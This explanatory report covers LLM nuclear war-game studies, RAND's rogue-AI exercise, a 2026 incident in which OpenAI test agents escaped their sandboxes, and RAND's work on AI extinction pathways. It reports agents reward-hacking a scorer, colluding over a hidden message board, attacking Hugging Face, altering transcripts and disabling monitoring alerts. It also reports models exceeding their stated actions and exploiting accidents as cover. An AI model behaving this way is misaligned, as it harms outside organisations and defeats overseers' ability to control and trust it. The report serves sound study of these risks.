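GPT-5.2's behavior changed the most between scenarios. It lost all four of its open-ended games against other models but won six of eight with a deadline. The highest level of escalation it typically reached rose from moving tactical weapons forward to threatening cities. Payne attributes the change mainly to time pressure, but the scenarios with deadlines also had different stories, some about national survival, so he can't fully separate the effects of the deadlines from those of the stories.

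### What the models wrote

The models produced about 780,000 words of reasoning before acting. In one game against itself, Claude wrote that "any further escalation risks catastrophic outcomes", but then launched several tactical strikes, arguing that if it backed down, "every rival worldwide will see that sustained pressure can defeat my resolve". Claude's actions matched its announcements 84 per cent of the time at low levels of conflict, which built trust, but at nuclear levels it usually did more than it had announced.

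Gemini treated its reputation for unpredictability as "a tool, not just a trait". GPT-5.2 tried to limit the damage even when it used nuclear weapons. It described its strikes as "strictly limited to military targets", but the simulation's accident rule turned them into all-out war.

The models were also poor at acting on their own warnings. Gemini wrote that GPT-5.2's repeated bluffs might hide a real strike but still predicted only another threat, and it lost to a nuclear attack on that turn.

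These explanations do not prove why a model acted as it did. Payne's procedure makes it more likely that the explanations and actions are connected, because each model had to write its assessment first and was shown it again when choosing an action. But in open-ended games, GPT-5.2 often described its losing position accurately and then did little about it.

### Did the game invite escalation?

Payne's rules rewarded force. If a model conceded while its opponent pressed on, it lost territory and therefore the game. A threat against cities gained its full value in territory only after one side had used a nuclear weapon, so using one made later threats more effective. Some scenarios encouraged force more directly. In one, Payne told both leaders that an enemy strike was coming and that "success requires decisive nuclear action". Accidents could only make things worse, and there were 46 of them,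 according to the forum post.

The 95 per cent figure is therefore a poor guide to how often a model would recommend nuclear weapons to a real government. The differences between models are more informative, because they all played under the same rules. Those rules did not force models to use nuclear weapons: in a scenario about keeping allies, GPT-5.2 played against itself for 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signalling. In another scenario, Claude played against itself and used nuclear weapons by the fourth turn.

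Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, argue against treating games between language models as war games, because people use war games to study human judgement and these games produce data about language models instead. They also think the escalation was predictable from the models' training data. Classic works of nuclear strategy are mostly about threats and resolve, and governments publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons because deterrence depends on it. Officials express their doubts in private, so those doubts are missing from the training data.

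Models are also trained on a lot of fiction, in which crises tend to get worse. This might make them more aggressive or less. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 whether to destroy a defenceless opponent when it was already winning. The model chose to launch in 40 per cent of runs in English and in none in Japanese. Touchent suggests that Japanese memories of the atomic bombings, passed on partly through films and comics, may have affected the model through its training data, but nobody outside the developer can check this.

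### The same model, two very different answers

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) is the closest later test, though not a strict replication. It gave eight models 151 scenarios written by experts, varied which real country the model was advising, and asked every question five times, producing about 380,000 answers. In the crisis scenarios, every model recommended using nuclear weapons in less than 2 per cent of answers, but recommended nuclear threats in 8 to 22 per cent, depending on the model.

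Jensen and Touchent both tested GPT-5.2. In Touchent's game, it launched a nuclear strike in at least 93 per cent of runs, whatever the language and whether or not it needed to launch to win. The difference from Jensen's results comes mostly from the question. Touchent designed his so that launching guaranteed victory, the victim could not retaliate, and nothing in the prompt mentioned casualties. He also presented it as a board game, because several models refused to answer when he asked directly about a nuclear strike. A percentage from any of these tests therefore describes how a model answered a particular question.

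The answers also varied when the question stayed the same. In Jensen's crisis scenarios, all five answers to a question agreed only 43 per cent of the time, and for 24 per cent of questions a model chose a nuclear option in some runs but not in others. Models chose nuclear threats or use 31 per cent of the time when advising North Korea and 10 per cent when advising the United States. Some of that difference may be sensible, since countries have different nuclear doctrines. Jensen and colleagues did not put the scenarios to human experts, so nobody knows whether people would have been more cautious or more consistent.

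Since 2024, researchers have found that newer models still escalate in competitive games, but that the result depends greatly on how they set up the test. Simple measures may reduce this tendency. In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) tried two that needed little expertise and got promising results in a 14-day war game. They used a small model without safety training, so the measures may work differently on other models.

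### Advice when a person makes the decision

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states (all except Israel and North Korea) have said in some form that people will remain in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Payne agrees that "no one is giving a chatbot the keys to missile silos" (Axios, *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios*, 2026), but he is concerned that AI already helps to advise strategists and shape their discussions.

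A president might choose from a list of options that staff have prepared with AI. If the model neglects concessions, as Payne's models did, the list might run from sanctions to a nuclear alert and leave out a private offer to withdraw. The president would have full control over the decision but might never consider that offer. Staff who asked the model only once also could not tell whether asking again would have produced different advice.

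This risk is plausible, though none of these simulations included human staff who could notice what was missing. Models can also suggest compromises when a question leaves room for them. Jensen and colleagues let models reject the listed options in a small sample of arms-control questions. The models did so in 14 of 24 answers, each time proposing conditional cooperation instead.

Time pressure makes such omissions harder to catch. Suppose a leader has 15 minutes to respond to a missile warning, and staff need ten of those minutes to prepare options. A model that did the work in one minute would leave the leader 14 minutes to think instead of five. But if the enemy also used AI to plan and move faster, the leader might have only five minutes in total, and no time to ask what the model had left out.

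### A war in which nothing malfunctions

AI that finds hidden weapons could lead to war even if it worked perfectly and people made every decision. Suppose one country's AI learns to locate another's mobile missiles. In a crisis, the second country fears losing the missiles in a first strike, so it moves them out of their bases and gets ready to fire as soon as it has warning of an attack. The first country sees the missiles leaving their bases, as it would before an attack, and may decide to strike while it still knows where they are.

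*Against racing to AGI* describes the same pressure. As disarming strikes become more feasible, nuclear powers move towards hair-trigger alert and have to take increasingly ambiguous signs of an attack seriously.

A successful disarming strike remains extremely difficult. According to AI Frontiers' *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, the attacker would have to prevent the victim from launching on warning, destroy its submarines within minutes and find its mobile launchers, all at the same time. If a country has 60 launchers and AI raises the chance of destroying each one from 50 to 95 per cent, the attacker still has only about a 5 per cent chance of destroying them all. But the expected number of surviving launchers falls from 30 to three, and a government might well doubt that three would be enough to deter an attack.

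Specialists are most confident about the survivability of submarines. In *Seeing Through "Transparent Oceans"*, Sanchez examined quantum sensors, satellites, advanced acoustics and AI. He found that only AI analysis of passive sonar, which listens for a submarine's noise, improves detection, and only incrementally. He judges that none of these technologies meaningfully threatens currently survivable missile submarines in the near term. Stefanick (2025) considers it very likely that protection will improve faster than the threat, leaving submarines reliable for at least 20 years. A navy can also use much of the submarine-hunting technology to protect its own submarines, for example by detecting vessels that are following them.

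Mobile missiles are more exposed. *AI and ISR*, a forum post on AI and military surveillance, argues that AI could combine radar images, sounds and electronic signals, and that a moderately large group of radar satellites could watch most likely deployment areas almost continuously. The older view that mobile missiles are hard to find relied heavily on the 1991 Gulf War, when American pilots struggled to locate Iraq's Scuds. CSIS's *Is the Hunt Back On?* cites recent attacks on strategic forces as a reason to reconsider that view, and judges China's force, which relies on mobile launchers, significantly less survivable than policymakers might expect.

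The danger therefore differs by country, because China and Russia have mobile land-based launchers to lose and the United States, Britain and France do not. Fearon recommended decoys and unpredictable movement, which would help protect the launchers without threatening anyone. Launching on warning would also save the missiles, but it would make a false alarm far more dangerous.

### False alarms and machine errors

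*Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, 2026) reports that American early-warning systems produced 1,152 moderately serious false alarms between 1977 and 1984, nearly three a week. Someone had to assess each one before ruling it out. If an AI system had done that job and wrongly confirmed one false alarm in a thousand on average, it would have had about a 68 per cent chance of making at least one such mistake over the same period.

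*Out of the Loop Again* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) sets out the arguments for and against automating nuclear systems. The few supporters point out that faster and stealthier weapons leave less time to respond, so an automatic response might preserve deterrence when people would be too slow. Critics think automation is highly dangerous. The Soviet Union used a computer program, VRYAN, to estimate the risk of an American first strike.

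A state whose system made a mistake could tell its rival, but the state might not want to admit it, and the rival might not believe it. The models in Payne's simulations could have announced their accidents, but some tried to benefit from them instead. Claude reasoned that one accident "may actually provide cover for this deliberate nuclear posturing".

### Smaller wars that draw in great powers

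Most research on AI and war concerns direct confrontation between great powers. In August 2026 Kempkey and colleagues argued that smaller wars deserve more attention, because AI could make them more likely to draw great powers into fighting each other. They describe three ways this could happen:

- Great powers back opposite sides, and an autonomous weapon hits one of their ships or advisers by mistake.
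- Disinformation and shifting alliances damage the trust that governments need in order to manage a crisis.
- Armies test AI weapons in small wars, and rivals rush to match what they see. In Ukraine, one AI system flags about 12,000 Russian targets a week.

None of the Cold War's dozens of proxy wars became a war between the superpowers. Kempkey and colleagues argue that the risk was still high, but that governments managed it, sometimes barely, with well-established communication channels and hours in which to decide. They express the risk as the product of the number of small wars, the chance that great powers join opposite sides, the chance of dangerous escalation, and the chance that efforts to calm the crisis fail.

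A hypothetical example shows why the share of crises that diplomats defuse matters. Suppose there are 50 small wars a year, great powers take opposite sides in 10 per cent of them, and 10 per cent of those escalate dangerously. If diplomats defuse 98 per cent of these crises, the risk of a great-power war is about 1 per cent a year. If AI leaves them less time and they defuse only 94 per cent, the risk triples to 3 per cent. The Cold War record is consistent with either level of risk.

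Kempkey and colleagues judge it "somewhat likely" that the first route will raise the risk, though they think the effect may be small. They say they use a British intelligence scale, but "somewhat likely" is not on it. They also acknowledge that backing a proxy can help a great power avoid direct conflict, that cheap drones may favour defenders, and that AI could improve early warning. They don't estimate the risk of war that begins directly between great powers, so they can't show how the two risks compare.

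## AI agents outside human control: an exercise and a real incident

AI might mislead the people giving orders in a nuclear crisis, but the AI agents in RAND's Robot Insurgency, another of its "Day After" games, act on nobody's orders. RAND ran the game four times over two months, starting in spring 2025. In July 2026, agents at OpenAI got out of a test and attacked another company, so a loss-of-control scenario can now be compared with a real event.

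### Twenty-six deaths in Los Angeles

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes the exercise. As in Viral Uplift, the players act as the National Security Council's Principals Committee. In the first turn, a massive cyberattack hits computer-controlled machines, including autonomous vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems. It kills 26 people in Los Angeles and causes disruption across the United States. Other countries report similar attacks, and nobody knows who is responsible.

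A week later, in the second turn, the players learn that AI agents carried out the attack and that no person controls them. The agents are spreading through computer systems around the world and have begun to take over factories. They do not communicate, and nobody knows their goals.

Of the 50 participants, 17 were current or former government officials and 33 were analysts from RAND and other research organisations. Eleven of the officials played in a single session with no analysts, while the other three sessions had six officials among 39 players. The findings therefore reflect the views of people who study AI policy more than those of people who have had to make decisions in a crisis.

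The exercise assumed the attack and did not estimate how likely it was. Smith and colleagues write that it is unclear how a loss of control might happen, but they emphasised it because experts often describe the potential harm as very large. Players in all four sessions found the government unprepared, which is evidence about its preparation but not about the likelihood of an insurgency.

### Why the attacker's identity decided the response

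In every session, players spent the first turn discussing who had done it, because their preferred response depended on the answer.

| Suspected attacker | Response the players favoured | China's place in it |
|---|---|---|
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war and move forces to pre-empt China elsewhere, for example in the Taiwan Strait | Enemy |
| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition | Desirable member |
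| Rogue AI agents | Lock down networks worldwide, very quickly | Necessary partner |

A government cannot easily mobilise against China while asking China to help shut down networks. It also cannot solve this problem by simply assuming the most likely culprit is responsible, because some wrong guesses would do more harm than others.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that China and rogue agents are the only suspects and that the right response to either scores 100 points. Cooperating with China after a Chinese attack scores −100, because it gives China time. Mobilising against China after an attack by rogue agents scores −200, because it could start a war with a country whose help is needed. At a 60 per cent chance of Chinese guilt, both responses have an expected score of −20. Mobilising is better if the chance is higher, and cooperating is better if it is lower. An American intelligence report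 that China was "likely" responsible would leave the president unsure which to do, because "likely" means a 55 to 80 per cent chance, a range that includes values on both sides of 60.

In such a position, a modest measure that helps whoever is responsible can beat both. If it scored only 10 points in either case, it would be the best choice whenever the chance of Chinese guilt was between 45 and 70 per cent. The players looked for measures of this kind and found several no-regret actions:

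- strengthening the cyberdefences of critical infrastructure and of military command and communications;
- isolating data centres that the attackers might have compromised;
- planning how to neutralise dangerous robots, drones and autonomous vehicles.

Isolating data centres fits the description least well because hospitals and banks may depend on them. The players asked for estimates of the economic and social side effects of their emergency measures.

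But players said that if they could not tell whether another attack was coming, they would favour more aggressive and disruptive action. An early, reliable account of which weakness the attackers had used would therefore be valuable even before anyone knew who they were.

### What the players found missing

Many players thought that the government could not cope with an attack like this, and that if rogue agents had spread as far as the scenario described, an effective response might be nearly impossible. Across the four sessions they named these missing capabilities:

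- a way to shut down particular vehicles, robots and infrastructure, working with the companies that make and run them;
- rapid analysis of an unfamiliar AI model, including who owns it and whether an attack was deliberate;
- options for deterring other states from taking advantage of the crisis;
- a means of counterattacking the agents;
- communications that the agents could not have compromised;
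- backups for essential systems such as finance, food and health care;
- a back channel to Beijing for discussing rogue AI.

They also wanted response plans written in advance, including rules of engagement for an opponent that lives mainly in computer networks.

Some of these wishes are hard to reconcile. In every session, some players wanted to keep developing AI during the crisis because they expected to need it for defence, but that work requires data centres that others might want to isolate. Players who discussed fitting shutdown switches to many products worried about security and civil rights. In two sessions, players considered what to tell the public. Some wanted citizens to destroy dangerous machines themselves, while others feared that vigilantes would wreck equipment the country would need for its recovery.

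### How agents in separate tests began to cooperate

The real incident involved research models that OpenAI was training in May 2026 and did not plan to release. Each agent worked in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer, and OpenAI meant most of them to work alone. On 12 May, an agent that could not finish its task left a note on a shared internal service, asking other agents for a missing file. According to OpenAI's technical report, agents were soon using the service as a message board, and by 26 May some had reached the internet without permission.

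OpenAI had several chances to stop this. One of its teams noticed some of the activity in late May. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff traced it to a hacking test in which agents were using the message board, but advised that the test could continue. On 4 July the agents' activity crashed the shared service. The security team's repair also erased the board. Testing resumed on 7 July, and by the next day the agents had built a new board. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that the leaders handling the crash did not know how the agents had been communicating.

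METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives the fullest account of what followed. Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, worked at OpenAI's offices for six days. They found that OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents and that roughly 1,200 of them used the new board, sending more than 70,000 messages and files by 13 July.

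People had left working login details for Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, exposed online, and on 10 July an agent found them. The attack began the next day, and about 700 agents joined it. OpenAI says the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) adds that agents also got into systems belonging to a customer of the cloud computing company Modal Labs and into an account at another service. Between 13 and 19 July the agents turned back to OpenAI's own network and gained administrator control of a research cluster.

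### What the agents were after

The agents were taking a test called ExploitGym. Each had to break into a piece of software through a specified flaw and retrieve a hidden text, much as in the challenges RAND used to compare AI agents with people. Some tasks were impossible because the flaw did not let anyone in. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident, and 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board were among those 198.

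Within hours, the agents had found a way to produce the hidden texts without breaking into anything, but they believed the automatic scorer would also check how they had obtained the texts. METR concludes that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, rather than to steal answers. OpenAI's version of the test did not check how the texts were obtained, so the attack could not have improved the agents' results.

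AI researchers call this reward hacking, which means getting a high score in a way the developer did not intend. OpenAI found that attempts to probe the test environment became more common during one of the model's training runs, and that training had reinforced them. Fortune (2026) quotes Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's account, as saying the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

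The agents also influenced one another. More than 90 per cent of the 533 agents already on the board some hours before the attack quickly joined in, often after writing that the work was outside their task. One stopped because it thought it should not harm real infrastructure, but resumed when another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline and it took the post for authorisation. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to run experiments that might help the others. A few refused to take part, and one called the attack "clearly unethical". A developer that tests agents one at a time could easily miss this behaviour.

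Many agents also aimed to tamper with the records of their actions. METR found altered entries in about 7 per cent of the transcripts it examined. These alterations were small trials, and the agents' stated purpose was to fool the scorer, not people. However, METR could not rule out having missed more sophisticated alterations.

METR had unusually good evidence about the agents' motives because it could read their private reasoning. But it had about 1,300 very long transcripts, so it relied heavily on other AI agents to analyse them, and it describes these as often unreliable. They ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack, though in a smaller role than the unreleased research model. METR and OpenAI agreed on the questions for the investigation, but OpenAI set the dates it covered and could redact non-public information. METR says the redactions left out nothing important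 to its conclusions except where noted. It did not study whether the agents involved in the attack would have done something worse in other circumstances.

### Discovery, repairs and a lawsuit

The San Francisco broadcaster KQED reports that Hugging Face detected the intrusion and shut it down on its own. When Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, OpenAI still did not know that its agents were responsible. On 19 July an alert about its own network led OpenAI to investigate, and it then asked Hugging Face to revoke some login credentials. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), OpenAI discovered its role when it learned that Hugging Face had already revoked them. OpenAI announced its involvement on 21 July.

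The company quarantined the research model, paused some training and put its largest planned training run on hold. It now requires automated monitoring of its most capable models' written reasoning during tests like these. After the most serious alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This rule deals with hesitation, which was only part of the problem. On 27 June, staff correctly worked out what the agents were doing but misjudged how much it mattered.

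Politicians responded quickly. On 3 August, the Iowa Attorney General announced that 15 states were jointly demanding information about the incident (*Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI*, 2026). In Congress, a Democrat and a Republican introduced an AI Kill Switch Act, and one of them cited the Hugging Face incident as a reason for it (quoted in thezvi, *AI #179 Part 2*).

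California sued OpenAI on 16 November. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the company misled the public about its safeguards and that its testing is a public nuisance (in law, an interference with rights that a community shares). It also alleges that OpenAI's agents attacked other targets, including foreign government databases of health information. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the complaint claims that OpenAI admitted to investigators more than 80 incidents of lost control during testing but had publicly disclosed only 27.

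OpenAI's spokesman told the Associated Press that the lawsuit singled the company out for a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified, and he pointed to the detailed reports OpenAI had published (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). No court has yet tested the state's allegations.

California is seeking $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants. If a court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations, the penalty would total $400,000, but it could be far larger if the court counted each misled customer separately. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged violations. Its request for court orders changing how the company tests its models matters more for security, because those orders could impose outside limits that Congress has not.

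### The scenario and the incident compared

| | Robot Insurgency | OpenAI and Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| **Scale** | Attacks on physical and computer systems worldwide | About 700 agents attacking one company, with smaller intrusions elsewhere |
| **Motive** | Unknown | Apparently to learn how to fool a test's scorer |
| **Spread** | Through computer systems around the world | From OpenAI's tests into several outside systems |
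| **Attribution** | Unknown for a week | OpenAI made the connection nine days after the attack began |
| **Harm** | 26 deaths and widespread disruption | Stolen credentials, code and data; no reported injuries |
| **Recovery** | Possibly beyond the government's ability | Hugging Face cut the agents off within days |

The most important difference between the exercise and the incident is how far the agents had spread. OpenAI's agents ran code on other companies' computers, but the models directing the attack were still running in OpenAI's tests. When, early on 12 July, many of those runs ended, activity against Hugging Face fell sharply. The agents in RAND's exercise did not depend on such tests, which is why its players considered counterattacks and the loss of whole communications networks, while OpenAI needed only to notice what was happening and stop the tests.

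The two cases are much more alike on attribution. Hugging Face could tell that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it, but not whose agent it was. According to thezvi's *More On An Internal OpenAI Model Hacking Into HuggingFace*, Hugging Face had already reported the break-in to the authorities by the time OpenAI realised what had happened. For several days, investigators could have been looking for a criminal gang or a foreign government. If the target had been a power company during a crisis over Taiwan, that delay could have been dangerous.

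The answer came from the company whose agents were responsible, after an alert about its own systems. A government might get no such help if the developer kept quiet, or if someone was running an open-weight model on private computers. Hugging Face's defenders also lacked some of the rapid analysis that RAND's players had asked for. SAN's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?* reports that safety restrictions prevented them from using commercial models from OpenAI and Anthropic to study the attack, so they used a different model.

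The known damage was small. Hugging Face said that the agents accessed five customer datasets and affected no other customer-facing models, datasets or applications. But the agents held credentials for Hugging Face's production systems and had far more access than they used. The harm was limited partly because they were looking for information about a test, and agents with the same access and a different aim could have done much more damage.

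### Was it only a failure of testing?

California makes the harshest case against OpenAI, rejecting talk of "rogue" AI in its complaint and calling the attack "entirely foreseeable". It alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. OpenAI's findings partly support this. The company had switched off many of the usual safeguards to measure what the models could do. In a later experiment, models were more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure during the same kind of test when OpenAI added the instructions and software it uses for the public version of ChatGPT. OpenAI also calculates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

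Those figures are less reassuring for a company that runs huge numbers of agents. If, hypothetically, one unprotected agent in 100 attacked real infrastructure, a hundredfold reduction would still leave 100 attackers in every million runs, and any one of them could pass on what it found. The monitoring estimate also comes from looking back at an attack that OpenAI already understood.

*The Hugging Face Incident*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, acknowledges that OpenAI may have botched the test environment, but argues that people who play the event down as anything other than a misaligned AI going rogue are missing the point. A model is misaligned when it pursues aims or uses methods its developer did not intend. OpenAI has moved towards this view. Its *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* says that the company first saw the break-in mainly as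 a security problem and later concluded that misaligned strategies for solving hard tasks had driven it.

Both explanations are partly right. Poor security explains how the agents got out and why nobody stopped them, but not why hundreds of them attacked a company that had nothing to do with their instructions. Calling the failure contained is also misleading, since it reached several outside organisations. California's view does not make the danger small, because if the attack was foreseeable, other developers that test powerful models carelessly can expect something similar.

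The incident makes the early part of RAND's scenario more credible. Agents escaped their isolation, cooperated without permission, attacked outside systems and went unrecognised for days, only months after the period in which RAND had set its game. They did not spread beyond their developer's ability to switch them off, and they did not attack machines that could kill people. Those later steps in the scenario turn a security breach into a national emergency, and the incident provides little evidence about how likely they are.

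Whether this was a loss of control depends on how quickly people must be able to regain it. OpenAI's first attempt failed without the company knowing, because the agents rebuilt their message board within about two days of the repairs. The second attempt worked because OpenAI stopped the tests.

### Expert judgements before and after July

Expert opinion has shifted quickly. In January 2026 the House of Lords Library still reported agreement that AI systems were not yet able to undermine human control. In May, Singapore convened scientists, AI developers and government safety institutes to agree on research priorities, and more than 100 people from 13 countries contributed to the resulting report. They found that models' ability to undermine control had become a major practical obstacle to safety testing, since a model that recognises a test may hide what it can do. They treated this as an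 early warning of loss of control, which implies that control had not yet been lost.

The report came out in July, but its conclusions mostly reflect earlier evidence because the meeting took place two months before the break-in. Two of its conclusions fit the incident well. The contributors judged that developers could have prevented many recent AI incidents with existing methods, and OpenAI now says the same of its monitoring. The contributors also warned that people may struggle to verify oversight once developers hand it to AI. METR's investigators faced a version of this problem when they had to rely on AI to read the transcripts.

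Some assessments since July are much more alarming. Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators, wrote in a personal capacity that the incident felt more than halfway to a full AI takeover. This is an impression, and its accuracy depends on how much of the remaining distance lies in the steps the agents never attempted. The policy researcher Justin Bullock, quoted by thezvi, more cautiously called the break-in one of the first real instances of a loss-of-control scenario.

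Evidence from the autumn bears on whether agents can take one of those remaining steps, stopping people from intervening. Boone reports that OpenAI disclosed in early October that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. OpenAI's case that it could have prevented the July attack rests largely on monitoring.

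## RAND's test of the claim that AI could cause human extinction

The most extreme claim about AI outside human control is that it could kill everyone. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) points out that most warnings of extinction are vague and lack concrete steps from present systems to a catastrophe. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic because he thought AI companies were acting irresponsibly, wrote in September 2026 that it is "very difficult to convey specific scenarios", according to ABC News' *A look at AI doomsday scenarios* (2026).

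In *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (May 2025), RAND researchers Michael Vermeer, Emily Lathrop and Alvin Moon tried to work out the steps by which AI could cause human extinction.

### A hypothesis that one scenario could refute

Vermeer explains the RAND team's method in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* The team started from the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is "conclusively an extinction threat". They then tried to refute it by working out how AI might use nuclear weapons, disease or the climate to kill everyone. They asked only whether AI could succeed, not whether it would try, and they did not count the collapse of civilisation as extinction.

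One working scenario would refute the hypothesis, but the failure of all three would not prove it, because a scenario nobody had examined might still work.

Extinction is also a very demanding standard. According to *Extinction of the human species*, a catastrophe would have to kill virtually everyone, in every environment where people live, and leave any survivors unable to support themselves or reproduce. Vermeer thinks a few thousand people could eventually revive the species. If 5,000 of the world's 8.2 billion people survived, that would be about one person in 1.6 million.

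### Nuclear war

Nine countries have just over 12,000 nuclear warheads between them. Vermeer's team concluded that some people would probably survive even if AI launched all the warheads. The explosions could not reach everyone, and the fires would produce less ash than the impact that wiped out the dinosaurs, even if the AI chose the most flammable targets. There are also too few warheads to contaminate all the usable farmland, since each would have to ruin about 4,000 of the world's roughly 48 million square kilometres of cropland and pasture.

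AI could provide a way to get the weapons fired. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity*, which quotes the study at length but wrongly calls it a war game, lists three possibilities. A government might give AI a role in launch decisions. AI might deceive the people who make those decisions, with propaganda about an enemy or false technical data. Or it might take control of nuclear systems without permission. ABC News reports that the team thought strict safeguards ruled out an AI-caused launch "at present" but thought this could change.

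They could find "no plausible way for AI to overcome existing constraints to cause extinction". That conclusion rests mainly on the size of nuclear arsenals, which would change with an arms race but not with better AI. In *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment*, a RAND study for the Department of Homeland Security, Willis, Narayanan and colleagues (2024) also judged that existing or foreseeable arsenals were unlikely to cause extinction, though states could conceivably build ones that would. Moon worked on the nuclear part of both studies, so their agreement is not fully independent.

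Other experts are less reassuring. *Humanity could become extinct by 2100* (Williams, 2026) reports that in October 2026 a commission of the medical journal *The Lancet* named two threats that might end humanity by 2100 in the most extreme scenarios: AI used to develop biological weapons, and nuclear war, which could cause a global famine.

### Engineered pathogens

A disease that killed 99.99 per cent of humanity would still leave more than 800,000 people. Vermeer's team thought an even deadlier disease was probably possible. But communities would isolate themselves once they understood the danger, and the AI would have to reach them or kill them some other way.

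By then the AI would have difficulty keeping itself running, because power stations and data centres need people. The team judged that the infrastructure AI currently depends on "would almost certainly shut down" once enough people had died.

AI would therefore have to contribute much more than scientific advice. It would need human helpers or capable robots to do the physical work, and a way to continue after any human helpers died. The trials in which AI helped novices more at a computer than in a laboratory cover only the beginning of this pathway.

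The team could not determine whether extinction by this route was likely, "but we cannot rule out the possibility".

### Deliberate heating of the climate

The team thinks faster warming from carbon dioxide would not be enough to cause human extinction, because people could move to places that remained habitable, if necessary near the poles. But industry can make gases that trap far more heat and stay in the atmosphere for hundreds or thousands of years. Vermeer estimates that a few hundred million tonnes of these gases, less than the mass of plastic people produce each year, would leave nowhere habitable.

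The main obstacle is the size of the operation. Making 300 million tonnes in ten years would require about 82,000 tonnes a day. An AI would have to organise this production, evade international monitoring, and hide its purpose and the effects until it was too late for governments to respond.

The researchers called this scenario "a true extinction threat and a potential falsification of our hypothesis", but wrote that it was "unclear how AI might be instrumental", since people could in principle do the same without it. The scenario is therefore better evidence that the gases are dangerous than that AI is. Restricting the gases, as Vermeer recommends, would reduce the danger whether a person or an AI wanted to use them.

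The team also acknowledged that an attacker might combine methods, so that no single one had to kill everyone. Survivors of a collapse would be more vulnerable to the next natural disaster, too. Judging each method separately may therefore understate the danger.

### Four abilities and their warning signs

Vermeer and his colleagues concluded that an AI would need four abilities to cause human extinction. Governments and developers could watch for signs of each.

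| What the AI would need | Possible warning signs |
|---|---|
| The objective of causing extinction | Models pursue mass harm in tests, or someone trains one to do so |
| Control of key physical systems | AI gains access to weapons, chemical plants or large numbers of robots that people cannot override |
| The ability to operate without human maintainers | Data centres, power stations and chip factories can run and repair themselves |
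| The ability to persuade or deceive people and avoid detection | AI recruits people under false pretences, alters records or hides its abilities from testers |

The third would be the easiest to detect, because it would require much of the economy to run without workers. It might still cause little alarm, since companies have ordinary commercial reasons to automate power stations and factories. An extinction objective would be the hardest to detect, especially if the model could also deceive its testers.

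Vermeer thinks it plausible that someone could create an AI with all four abilities, perhaps unintentionally. But he says none of the extinction scenarios could happen by accident, because each would require a long and deliberate effort.

### "Cannot be ruled out" and "likely"

When researchers say they cannot rule out a pathway, they mean they looked for an obstacle that would certainly block it and found none. The probability could still be one in ten or one in ten million. To call the pathway likely, they would need evidence that someone would attempt it and that each step would probably work. The RAND team had no such evidence about pathogens, but it also did not call extinction from a pathogen unlikely.

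A scenario can also be physically possible but very unlikely. The climate scenario has the firmest physical basis of the three, yet it may be the least likely because so many factories would have to go unnoticed for so long.

Headlines often blur this distinction. Euronews (2026) reported the Lancet commission's findings under the title *Malicious use of AI may end humanity by 2100, study says*. Common Dreams' *'Malicious Use' of AI, Nuclear War Pose Extinction Threat to Humanity* (2026) adds that the likelihood of both dangers "remains low". The two are compatible, but a reader of only the Euronews headline could easily mistake a possibility for a forecast.

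Willis and colleagues cite surveys in which the median AI researcher put the chance of an "extremely bad" long-run outcome, such as extinction, at 5 per cent in 2016, 2 per cent in 2019 and 5 per cent in 2022. These figures measure opinion, and Vermeer's team doubted that such estimates were much use to policymakers. A list of the abilities AI would need to cause extinction at least suggests where to intervene.

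In Scientific American, Vermeer opposes halting AI development over an uncertain catastrophe, arguing that a shutdown makes sense only if people care little about AI's benefits. But a five-year pause would only delay those benefits, and whether the delay was worthwhile would depend on the probability of disaster, which his team did not estimate. He proposes reducing nuclear weapons, improving pandemic surveillance and doing more AI safety research instead. These measures are easier to defend because they would also help against lesser disasters.

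### "Entropy and chaos" without superintelligence

Willis and colleagues had asked a broader question in 2024. Congress wanted to know about threats to civilisation over the next 30 years, so the 2024 assessment covered catastrophes that most people would survive. It compared AI with asteroids, supervolcanoes, pandemics, nuclear war and climate change.

The RAND researchers found AI fundamentally different from the other dangers because it has no physical effect of its own. It makes other dangers worse, either because malicious people use it or because it fails in ways that are hard to notice and correct. The researchers describe this as "adding entropy and chaos" to problems that are already very hard to solve, and say that existing or near-future AI could do it without superintelligence. AI would sometimes reduce a risk, for example by helping to detect a pandemic.

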